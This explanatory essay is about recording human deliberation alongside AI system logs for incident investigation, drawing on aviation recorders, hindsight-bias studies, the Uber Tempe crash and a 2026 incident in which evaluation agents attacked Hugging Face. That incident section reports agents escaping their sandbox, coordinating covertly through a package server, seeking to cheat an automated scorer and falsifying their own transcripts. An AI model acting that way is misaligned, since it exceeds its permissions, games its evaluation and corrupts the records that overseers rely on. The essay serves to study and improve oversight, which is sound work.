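# Recording Human Deliberation Alongside AI System Logs for Incident Investigation

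## What a paired record is

A paired record combines, on one timeline, a record of what people said and decided with a record of what an AI system received, did and displayed. Many organisations now run AI systems under human supervision, where the system proposes or takes an action and a person approves it, watches it or can stop it. When the system and the people fail together, an investigator has to find out whether the system's output misled the people, whether the output was correct but they misread it, or whether they understood it well enough and chose badly. The first calls for a change to the system, the second for a change to how it presents information, and the third for a change to the rules and pressures under which people decide. Investigators need both records to tell these causes apart.

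In an invented example, an online shop uses an AI system to manage its data storage. At 2:10 one night, the system requests permission from the on-call engineer to delete a storage volume. The screen correctly shows that nobody has read the volume for 90 days and that it holds last year's order records. The engineer approves within a minute. In the morning, the accounts department finds its records gone, and there is no other copy.

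If the investigator has only the system's logs, they show that the message was accurate, so the system did not mislead anyone. But a click on the approval button looks the same whether the engineer skimmed past half the message or read all of it and decided that the disk space mattered more. If the investigator has only the engineer's account, the engineer says a week later that they did not realise the volume held order records. If that is right, the engineer did not knowingly make a bad choice, but the screen may have been wrong or the engineer may have misread it.

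A recording of a call the engineer made to a colleague at 2:10 turns up later, and it shows that the engineer had understood the screen and made a bad assumption about backups. The engineer reads the whole message aloud, the colleague says that accounts surely keeps its own copy, and they agree to go ahead. The logs and testimony together had seemed to settle the matter as a misreading. The engineer's later account was wrong, whether or not the engineer gave it in good faith.

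### The human half and the machine half

A paired record combines a deliberation record with telemetry. The deliberation record contains the speech, chat messages, calls and written decisions of the people who operate or supervise the system. Telemetry contains the inputs, outputs, tool use, settings, alerts and times that the system logs automatically.

Much current work on telemetry concerns agents, AI systems that take a series of actions with software tools to complete a task. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, use "log" for any record that the use of an AI system generates, including prompts, responses, the results that tools return, timestamps and error codes. The log of one agent's run is its transcript. According to AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a post by the UK's AI Security Institute,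 a transcript contains the initial instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, its tool calls and what the tools returned. (Aviation investigators use the same word for a written version of cockpit speech, which is a different thing.)

Transcripts often include a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while working towards an action. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers keep this trace because it can contain false assumptions or openly stated plans. It cites an OpenAI agent whose trace revealed a plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping tests of its code. The trace reads like deliberation, but the paper warns that it does not always match the process that produced the action. It is therefore uncertain evidence about the model, and it cannot show what the people supervising the model were thinking.

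That second limit applies to telemetry in general. Ezell and colleagues adapt methods developed in aviation for analysing human error to sort an AI agent's failures into errors of observation, understanding, decision and execution. They want developers to keep activity logs, system documentation and information about tools. People appear in these records mainly as the source of prompts. If two supervisors argued over whether an alert mattered, the records would not include the argument unless one of them typed it into the system.

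Two proposals come closer to a paired record. CSIRO's *RAI Black Box*, a design pattern from Australia's national science agency, records the behaviour of both system and operator, with times and locations, so that investigators can study accidents and near misses (errors or hazards that could have caused harm but did not). Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, proposes keeping approval requests, escalations, warnings and human decisions alongside agents' messages and tool calls. The design stores a cryptographic fingerprint of each selected record outside the agents' reach, so that anyone can later check whether the record has changed. As Brömme acknowledges, a matching fingerprint does not show that the original record was truthful or complete, and the paper presents an architecture without testing it empirically. The scheme sorts evidence into exchanges between agents,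 between agents and people, and between agents and other systems, but has no class for conversation among people. In the example of the deleted records, it would preserve the engineer's approval but not the phone call that explains it.

### Why aircraft carry two recorders

Aviation faced the same gap decades ago and began by recording the machine. After a series of airline crashes in the early 1940s, American regulators twice ordered airlines to fit a flight recorder and twice withdrew the order, in 1944 and 1948, because no suitable device existed. A lasting rule came in 1957, according to *Aviation Recorder Overview* (Grossi, 2006), a history by a recorder specialist at the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). It gave airlines until July 1958 to equip larger aircraft flying above 25,000 feet with a crash-protected device that recorded altitude, airspeed, heading and vertical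 acceleration against time. Early models scratched these readings onto metal foil that moved about six inches an hour, so an entire accident could occupy a tenth of an inch. Grossi writes that with such sparse data, investigators could at best establish what had happened, with little certainty about why.

In Melbourne, meanwhile, the research scientist David Warren had worked on the investigation of the unexplained crashes of the Comet, the first jet airliner, and thought a recording from inside the aircraft would have helped. He built a demonstration recorder that stored up to four hours of speech along with instrument readings, so a single device held an early paired record. *Dave Warren*, a biography published by Defence Science and Technology Group, the Australian government agency that now includes his laboratory, describes years of official indifference. After a fatal crash at Mackay,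 Queensland, in 1960, Australia became the first country to require cockpit voice recording.

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Agency (FAA, later the Federal Aviation Administration) found in a 1960 study that recording crew speech over cockpit noise was feasible. It issued its own requirement in 1964. *Written Statement of Christopher Julius, NTSB* (Julius, 2004) quotes the agency's reason, which was that the recordings would supply "firsthand information of the flight crews' observation and analysis of conditions". A deliberation record has much the same purpose. The Air Transport Association argued that the effort would be better spent on flight data and other existing recorders.

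The two recorders have kept these roles since then, though the roles overlap more than the names suggest. According to NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)*, the data recorder on a newly built aircraft must track at least 88 measurements, and some track more than 1,000 others, including autopilot mode and smoke alarms. The voice recorder picks up conversation and radio calls, but also engine noise, stall warnings and clicks, from which investigators can often work out engine speed or when a system failed. The data recorder also captures some of what the pilots did, which helps investigators tell whether a pilot caused a rudder movement. After two fatal Boeing 737 accidents, the NTSB asked for recorders to log both the crew's control inputs and the resulting movements of the control surfaces, and a 1997 rule required it.

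A 1991 crash shows how one half of a paired record can make up for damage to the other. A Lauda Air Boeing 767 broke up over Thailand, and fire destroyed the data recorder's tape. Grossi reports that the crew's comments on the voice recording indicated trouble with a thrust reverser, the mechanism that redirects an engine's thrust to slow an aircraft after landing. Investigators also recovered stored fault messages from the engines' electronic control units, a record that nobody had designed to survive a crash. The messages from the left engine gave details of a reverser that had deployed without a command.

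Aligning the two halves of a paired record takes work. The two aircraft recorders are required to keep only relative time, so investigators align them by finding the same events on both, such as radio transmissions, and then use air traffic control recordings to establish the local time. An AI operations team would face a similar problem if its chat service, telephone system and agent logs each used a separate clock. An error of a few seconds could make an engineer's decision appear to come before the warning that prompted it.

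Aviation's paired record is also incomplete, because neither recorder films the cockpit. Investigators must infer what the crew saw from instrument readings and conversation. NTSB's *Install Crash Resistant Recorders* reports that after 20 years of calls for cockpit image recorders, the FAA still does not require them in commercial airliners. AI systems have an advantage here because software can log the text it displays, but investigators still need the deliberation record to determine whether anybody read it.

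### Why memory is a weak substitute

Cockpit recordings are valuable partly because crews often die in crashes. People who supervise AI systems usually survive and can answer questions, so the case for recording them depends heavily on how well they remember. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) treats a person working alongside an AI assistant as an "implicit audit trail" who can reconstruct decisions from memory. After OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, said the access outside investigators need includes interviews and complete transcripts, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

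One problem with this is that people forget. An engineer who approves dozens of routine requests in a shift has little reason to remember any of them until one goes wrong. By then the engineer knows how it turned out, and that knowledge can alter the memory, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias.

Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, measured it using President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Before each trip, they asked Israeli students to estimate the probability of fifteen possible outcomes, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. After the trip, without warning, they asked the same students to recall their original numbers, or reconstruct any they had forgotten, and then to say which events they believed had happened. For events they thought had happened, about three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than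 they really had. The share was 67% when the questionnaires were about two weeks apart and 84% when they were three to six months apart, although that difference was statistically borderline. For events they thought had not happened, the pattern was weak, with 57% tending to remember lower probabilities than they had given, which was not reliably more than chance.

Students forecasting diplomatic news are in a different situation from engineers recalling their own decisions, so the experiment doesn't show how large the distortion would be in an AI control room. It does suggest that after a failure, people would tend to remember having thought it more likely than they did. A colleague who raised no objection might sincerely recall having had doubts. If the bias does grow over months, late interviews are less reliable than early ones.

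Investigators also know the outcome. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper), Fischhoff gave people short accounts of historical events and clinical cases and told some of them how each had ended. In all 24 comparisons, reporting an outcome made it seem more likely, by about 11 percentage points on average. People told the outcome also overestimated what others had known without it. The finding is less secure than its fame suggests, because FORRT's replication database entry on the 1975 paper, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists two failed replications alongside one successful one with 890 participants. A recording gives others a fixed account of what people said beforehand, which they can use to check an investigator's judgment that the danger was obvious. It does not remove the investigator's own hindsight, because the investigator still listens to it knowing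 the outcome.

### Three purposes of a record

The recording of the 2:10 phone call could serve investigation, routine learning, or the assignment of blame or liability. An investigator would use it to explain a single event, the loss of the order records. The head of operations might prefer to hear fifty such calls, mostly from nights when nothing went wrong, to learn whether engineers routinely assume that backups exist. A lawyer acting for a customer would want it as proof of carelessness. The engineer has much more to fear from the lawyer than from the investigator. Arguments over who may hear a recording, and how long anyone should keep it, usually depend on which of these purposes it will serve.

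The FAA tried to settle this at the outset. According to Julius, it said in 1964 that it required voice recorders only to help determine the causes of accidents and occurrences. Under its regulations, it does not use the recordings to fine anyone or to act against a pilot's certificate. But the agency admitted that it could not bind the courts, and a Texas state court later ordered Delta Air Lines to give an accident recording to a local television station. Local and national television then broadcast the crew's voices. In 1990 Congress barred litigants from obtaining a recording unless a judge reviews it in private and decides that a party needs it for a fair trial.

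The use of recorders for routine learning developed separately. Grossi credits digital recorders, which arrived in the early 1970s, with making it practical to use flight data to prevent accidents as well as explain them. Airlines could also fit a quick access recorder, which was easy to download and usually captured far more measurements. Because these devices record instrument readings, their history offers little guidance on whether an organisation learns anything by regularly reviewing what its staff say to one another, or on how staff respond to such reviews.

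The closest well-studied case of recording a professional team together with its machines is the operating-room recorder, which captures synchronised video, audio, patient signals and device data during surgery. *Enhancing Surgical Safety and Efficiency* (Siegel, Rotärmel and colleagues, 2025) compares it to an aircraft's black box and contrasts it with traditional reviews of surgical harm, which often rely on limited paperwork and memory.

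## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Investigators had extensive telemetry, including the reasoning traces of more than a thousand agents. They published far less about the people running the test, giving only a handful of dated actions and almost no reasons for them. The incident therefore shows roughly how far an investigation can get with AI system logs alone.

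### What staff saw and did

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without direct internet access. The company switched off some of its usual safeguards so that the scores would reflect a model's full ability. It intended each agent to work alone, but the agents could all install software from the same internal package server, Artifactory.

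In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI traces the incident to training runs that spring. On 12 May, an agent that could not find a file it needed left a note on Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board. By 26 May, agents had also found a way onto the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. OpenAI does not identify the team or say what the team did next.

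On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required". Agents had gained administrator access to the server the evening before, and it is unclear from the report whether the responders knew this.

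Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic knocked Artifactory offline. Responders investigating on 5 July found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone or something had taken administrator control. They shut the server down, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Engineers then blocked the known weakness and started a rebuilt server. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post that accompanied the technical report, the rebuild also wiped the message board as a side effect. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

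Agents reached the internet again on 8 July and set up a new message board the same day. Between 10 and 13 July, they used it to coordinate the break-in at Hugging Face. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

A new alert on 19 July started another internal investigation, which at first seemed unrelated to Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted the company so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own breach. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment OpenAI learned that it was responsible. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

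Stopping the run that the advice of 27 June concerned might not have prevented the breach. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs launched on or after 7 July, using a rebuilt server and a different weakness. The restart was therefore the last major decision before the attack. The observation in late May may also have mattered more than it first appears. The research model behind most of the attack was in training while the first message board existed, and OpenAI later found that serious forms of unauthorised communication had risen sharply during one of the training runs that contributed to that model. Acting on the May observation might have changed what the model learned.

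### What the machine record contained

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 30 July and 16 August. The investigators took no payment, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis.

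On the first visit, they started with about 80 transcripts and a partial copy of the message board. They asked for more, and OpenAI supplied about 200 further transcripts and the full set of 1.2 million board entries. Most entries were fragments of files. Once the fragments were reassembled, the board held more than 70,000 messages and files, which about 1,200 agents had sent in under a week. Roughly 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

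OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much this left out, the team sampled messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Most of those agents were missing. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger scale and found that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the agents' activity. It then provided 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had touched the main board, which brought the total to about 1,300 after removing duplicates. The team took a new sample of 100 messages and matched 99 to an agent in the larger set, 93 of them to the exact action that sent the message.

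The larger set changed the findings. Until its third visit, the team did not know that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts, and it could not piece together the large joint projects from which the attack grew. If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, the published account would have relied on material selected by the company under investigation, and nobody would have known how much was missing.

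Even the final set of transcripts gave only approximate start and end times for each agent, and no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them within the time and computing power available, so the team estimated them. Resets of the virtual computers had also erased an estimated 3% to 4% of the agents' activity. These gaps are tolerable in a history of the attack but would be more serious in a paired record, where investigators might need to know whether an agent acted before or after a responder looked at an alert.

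The volume of the transcripts was a harder problem. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so three people could not read them all. Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model that about 5% of the agents in the attack had also run on. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. The team found no case of the model lying in its analysis but was not confident that it would have noticed one. It judged that a person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the work would have been impossible in six days without AI.

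Despite these weaknesses, the telemetry explains much of why the agents behaved as they did. ExploitGym included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among them. The test's creators had suspected that some of the tasks might be impossible, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but their reasoning traces show that they expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained those answers.

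The METR and Redwood team had an AI model sort the stated motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It tagged 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it. The team did not check these labels closely, and a reasoning trace may not reflect what drove an action. The labels still give the public a rough account of why these agents joined, but there is no public account of why a few on-call staff let the June run continue.

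### Transcripts that were false in places

The agents falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts the team evaluated, or about 7%. Their reasoning traces suggest that they wanted to fool the automated scorer, which they expected to read the transcripts, but OpenAI's scorer did not check them. The agents expressed little interest in deceiving human investigators, but the false entries would also have misled an investigator who read them.

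The falsified portions were small. Wijk and colleagues describe them as obvious tests of a technique and found no transcript in which an agent had used it extensively. They acknowledge that more careful falsification would have been harder to detect. Their own earlier search for deception, run on fewer transcripts, had missed even these entries.

OpenAI says in its technical report that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but the outside team found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI had given it. These findings are hard to reconcile, though they could both be true if the transcripts came from a different log than the one the graders and monitors read. Neither organisation explains the difference, and the outside team did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Anyone relying on these records would need to know which log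 they came from.

The agents had corrupted the system logs, which investigators tend to treat as objective. The cryptographic fingerprints that Brömme proposes would not have exposed this, because the entries were already false when the system logged them.

The investigators caught the falsification largely because they had other records to compare. Agents described in their reasoning traces what they were doing to the transcripts and announced their successes on the message board. A search found no evidence that agents had manipulated their own reasoning to fool the scorer. If they had, the false entries would have been much harder to find. The practical lesson is to collect telemetry through several independent channels, at least one of which the agent cannot alter.

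A deliberation record needs similar protection. During the attack, agents obtained working credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform. If an organisation relies on its workplace chat to show what staff decided, an intruding agent might reach that evidence.

### The missing reasons

OpenAI's technical report contains only one sentence about the advice given on 27 June, and it leaves unclear who made the decision. It says on-call staff "advised" against stopping, which suggests that somebody else decided. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff "determined" that the run did not need to stop, which would make the decision theirs. If they only gave advice, an investigator would want to speak to whoever accepted it.

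Several explanations fit the published facts. The responders may have seen only the network activity and not known that agents already had administrator access. They may have seen everything and thought it normal, since the test was meant to measure how well agents could hack. Or they may have been worried but reluctant to interrupt work that others wanted finished, or unsure whether they had the authority to do so. The telemetry would look much the same in each case, with an alert, an investigation and a run that continued.

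The explanation matters for judging OpenAI's remedies. Under its new rules, staff who receive a serious alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. That would help responders who are unsure what triggered an alert, but the responders of 27 June had already traced theirs to its source. If they considered the agents' conduct acceptable in a hacking test, colleagues who shared that view might dismiss a similar alert as a false positive within half an hour. OpenAI also plans to define which behaviour requires escalation, which should help with that problem, and to clarify who can pause an evaluation. None of the four parts of the planned protocol mentions recording responders' reasons.

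OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring reasoning traces would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running. That is useful, but the claim is about detection, and detection worked on 27 June.

The responders knew on 27 June that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, and a separate team had seen an agent using the board in May. Yet on 5 July, according to the same technical report, the board's existence was "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident detection and response. The information may have stopped with the on-call staff, which would call for a better reporting route. Or it may have been passed up in a form that made it sound unimportant, which would call for clearer descriptions of what agents are doing.

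OpenAI's public account of this point seems to have changed during August. After its executives spoke at the Black Hat security conference early in the month, Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reported that the company had discovered the agents' messages and shut the operation down in early July. Three weeks later, OpenAI said the board was cleared as a side effect of repairs by people whose leaders did not know the board existed. The journalist may have misunderstood the talk, or OpenAI's own understanding may have improved. Messages between responders from 5 to 7 July would probably settle this.

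News coverage can also describe a company as if everyone in it knew the same things. According to the summary in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI saw models escape in late May and let the evaluation run. The technical report attributes the May observation to an internal team and the June advice to on-call staff. Nothing published establishes that either group knew what the other had seen.

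The table below sets out what a deliberation record would have to show at each point.

| Date | What OpenAI staff did | What a deliberation record would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team noticed use of the message board and forbidden internet access | Whether the team reported it, to whom, and how seriously it described the problem |
| 27 June | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop | What the alert and logs showed them, whom they consulted, whether they considered pausing the run or isolating the server, and who accepted their advice |
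| 5–6 July | Responders found the deeper compromise and repaired the server | Whether anyone connected it with the June alert, and what they told leaders |
| 7 July | OpenAI allowed cybersecurity evaluations to resume | Who approved the restart, what they knew about the agents' communication, and what objections they heard |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer | Whether anyone suggested that OpenAI's own agents might be responsible |

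OpenAI may already hold much of this information, since on-call teams often work through chat channels and incident tickets, and responders opened a formal security incident on 5 July. But the company's published table of key technical events has no entry for the May observation or the alert of 27 June, although it lists the agents' actions from April onwards, usually to the minute.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, criticized the technical report for containing essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models, "nor any OpenAI employee reasoning either". The lack of model reasoning is less serious than it sounds, since OpenAI's blog post and the METR and Redwood report both quote the models extensively, but the criticism about employee reasoning is still valid.

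OpenAI says that the technical report covers technical lessons and that a separate review of how it responds to such incidents is still under way. It concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI also says it first understood the incident primarily as a security problem and only later as one of models pursuing their tasks in unacceptable ways. This may partly explain how OpenAI responded, since a security team trained to look for intruders might repair a server competently without asking why the agents had attacked it.

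The appeal to hindsight is partly reasonable, since everyone reading about the 27 June alert now knows what happened two weeks later. But hindsight also makes it hard to tell a reasonable judgment from a careless one. If the responders discussed the risk and had sound grounds for thinking the sandbox would contain it, a record of that discussion would be their best defence.

### The terms of the outside investigation

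The METR and Redwood team could not fill this gap because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned remedies. The agreement listed seven questions, covering the models involved, their instructions, their actions and reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed.

The team spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, but asked them about the agents' behaviour and how OpenAI had assembled the data. METR had called for fuller investigations that would include staff interviews. Independent researchers would lead the work or review it closely, and would be able to run the models themselves. METR expected this to take weeks or months. But the questions it wanted answered, as The Decoder lists them, concern the models' conduct, the training that produced it and whether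 the developer's fixes would work. Interviewers could pursue those questions without asking staff why the evaluation continued after 27 June. To examine that, investigators would need explicit permission to look at human decisions.

Critics have concentrated on another limit, OpenAI's control over the text. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. The team's private version contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from reasoning traces. OpenAI allowed 30 and the team paraphrased others. The team also could not run the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had cut off access to it, including for its own researchers. Commenting on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation*, one reader argued that OpenAI's "broad editorial control" meant that nobody could call the report independent. There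 was also a question about why OpenAI needed to keep the model from its own researchers.

Wijk and colleagues are more favourable, calling the exercise "an excellent precedent" and praising OpenAI for bringing in outsiders while its own inquiry was still going on. Their report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. They worried that a harsh experience might discourage AI companies from inviting investigators in future. They admit that this affected some of their judgments during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their findings.

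Some evidence suggests that OpenAI did not steer the report towards favourable conclusions. It invited the team back twice when the data proved incomplete, and the final version contains more damaging findings than the earlier drafts could have, including the falsified transcripts. That does not fully answer the critics, because outsiders cannot see what was redacted and have to trust the team's statement that nothing important is missing. For understanding the human decisions, though, the redactions matter less than the report's scope, because the team had agreed not to examine OpenAI's response.

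### What emerged in the autumn

Part of a deliberation record became public through the press on 29 September. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a New York Times article based partly on internal emails. Months before the attack, two employees wrote to top executives that they were worried about inadequate monitoring of new models during testing. According to the Times, executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said no new security measures followed.

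If the report is accurate, it adds a motive that OpenAI's account does not mention, pressure to meet a release date, and makes the third explanation for the 27 June advice somewhat more plausible. But the emails were written an unknown time before that advice and concern monitoring in general. They do not establish that the on-call staff had heard of them or felt the same pressure. Leaked messages are also a poor substitute for a complete record, because the leaker chooses which ones the public sees. Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, predicted that the story would be "Exhibit One" if anyone sued OpenAI, and the prospect of messages being used as evidence gives companies a reason not to write such things down.

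Two days later, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on its investigation of the incident, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports the competing explanations. OpenAI said all three had mishandled sensitive information and shown a pattern of misconduct, and it did not connect the dismissals with METR or Hugging Face. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. The third, Jasmine Wang, said OpenAI had accused her of accessing an executive's email, and that it had given her that access for recruiting work.

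Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. OpenAI may have had good grounds for the dismissals, but they could still affect other staff. In a joint letter published on 8 October, the three wrote that current employees were afraid to speak up, and that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access. They have an obvious interest in saying so. But an investigator asking about 27 June would now have to rely on months-old memories from people who saw colleagues lose their jobs after working on the same inquiry.

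## Two self-driving car accidents, 2018 and 2023

The outside investigators at OpenAI had a detailed record of the AI agents but very little on what staff were thinking. Investigators of two self-driving car accidents had useful evidence about both the people and the cars. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, a camera filmed the person supervising the car. In San Francisco in 2023, the car was empty, but the company's employees wrote to one another through the night about what had happened.

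### The Uber test vehicle in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. Uber had fitted the car with an experimental automated driving system, which had been in control for about 19 minutes. The only person on board was a vehicle operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the system's log and from a camera pointed at the operator.

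The system detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It assigned each object a class, such as vehicle or bicycle, and predicted the object's path from that class and its earlier positions. Whenever the class changed, the system discarded the earlier positions. Its design also did not account for jaywalkers.

If a collision could be prevented only by hard braking, the system waited one second before acting and did not alert the operator. Uber added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. If, after that second, even the hardest braking the system allowed could not prevent the crash, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. Uber relied on the operator to notice a real emergency before the alert.

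| Seconds before impact | Vehicle's log | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | No detection yet; car reaches 44 mph | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian and classes her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar classes her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Class switches repeatedly between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
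| 2.6 | Class changes to bicycle, at first stationary, then travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; system plans a path around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, directly in the car's path; one-second delay begins | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Delay ends; alert sounds and system plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
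| 0.02 | Steering input switches the system off | Starts to steer left |
| 0 | Impact at about 39 mph | |
| 0.7 after | Brake input | Brakes |

The two columns together show that the alert did not make the operator look up. She raised her eyes about a second before the impact, and the alert came only 0.2 seconds before it. Neither record shows why she looked up.

The main finding about the operator also depended on both the log and the video. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, just as the pedestrian was entering the lane beside it, and from then on she would have been in an attentive driver's normal field of view. Using the positions in the log and the grip of the road surface, investigators calculated that the car could have stopped in time if the operator had braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds. They concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four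 seconds to see the pedestrian and react, while the video showed that this operator had about one. The log alone would have shown only that the operator steered too late, which could also happen to someone who was watching the dark road but couldn't make out a figure on it.

Another recording could easily have supported that more forgiving explanation. On the forward-facing video, the pedestrian emerges from the darkness only about two seconds before impact, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable. NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same time of night could see much further than the video suggested. In a police test four days after the crash, an officer driving the car could make out a stand-in for the pedestrian from 637 feet away. The officer was driving at 5 mph and presumably knew to expect someone, so the test was easier than the real situation, but 637 feet is well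 beyond the roughly 350 feet at which the radar first detected the pedestrian. A recording of what was in front of a person is therefore an imperfect guide to what that person could see. The same is true of a saved copy of an AI system's screen, because the operator may have had a smaller monitor or another window on top.

The inward-facing camera showed where the operator looked but not what she was looking at. She told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse, and that just before the crash she had been using the dashboard tablet on which operators reported events. The tablet's log showed that she had not touched it in the 19 minutes before the crash. Before the drive, the camera had filmed her taking a phone from a backpack and placing it at the bottom of the console, out of view. Police obtained records from streaming companies showing that her account had played a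 television show continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m.

While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards that spot, once for 26.5 seconds. Her account conflicted with the tablet log and the video, and without those records investigators would have had little reason to doubt it. The records don't prove that she was watching the show every time she looked down.

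Investigators needed only the log and an explanation of the design to understand the system's errors. The system tracked the pedestrian for 5.6 seconds but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own automatic braking while its system was in control, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. Its braking would have avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

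The NTSB used company documents and interviews to work out why Uber had left one person to do this job unchecked, since neither the log nor the video showed the reasons. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Managers could review the inward-facing videos but rarely did, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. In the 11 months to February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy through such reviews, then dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever checked this operator's videos, although she had completed the route 73 times with the system in control. Uber had no safety division. Its operators said they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and their training covered jaywalking, but the software did not allow for it.

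These findings changed the explanation of the crash. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but it also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators as contributing causes. An investigator who had only the paired timeline could easily have attributed the crash to the operator alone.

Removing the second operator also meant there was no conversation in the car to record. The important discussions took place earlier in Uber's offices, when the company decided that one operator was enough and a one-second delay was acceptable. To explain those decisions, the NTSB relied on the reasons Uber gave after the crash. A company explaining itself to investigators has an incentive to give its most respectable reason, so messages written when the decisions were made would have been better evidence.

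Uber held almost all of the machine evidence. It gave the NTSB data and video for the whole trip, along with a playback of what the sensors had detected, and investigators built their timeline from these. Their one independent check was data from Volvo's control modules, which had recorded the seconds around the impact. The two sets of data overlapped only on the car's motion, and there they agreed. Investigators could not use the modules to check how Uber's software had classified the pedestrian, so they had to trust Uber's log on that point.

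### The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco

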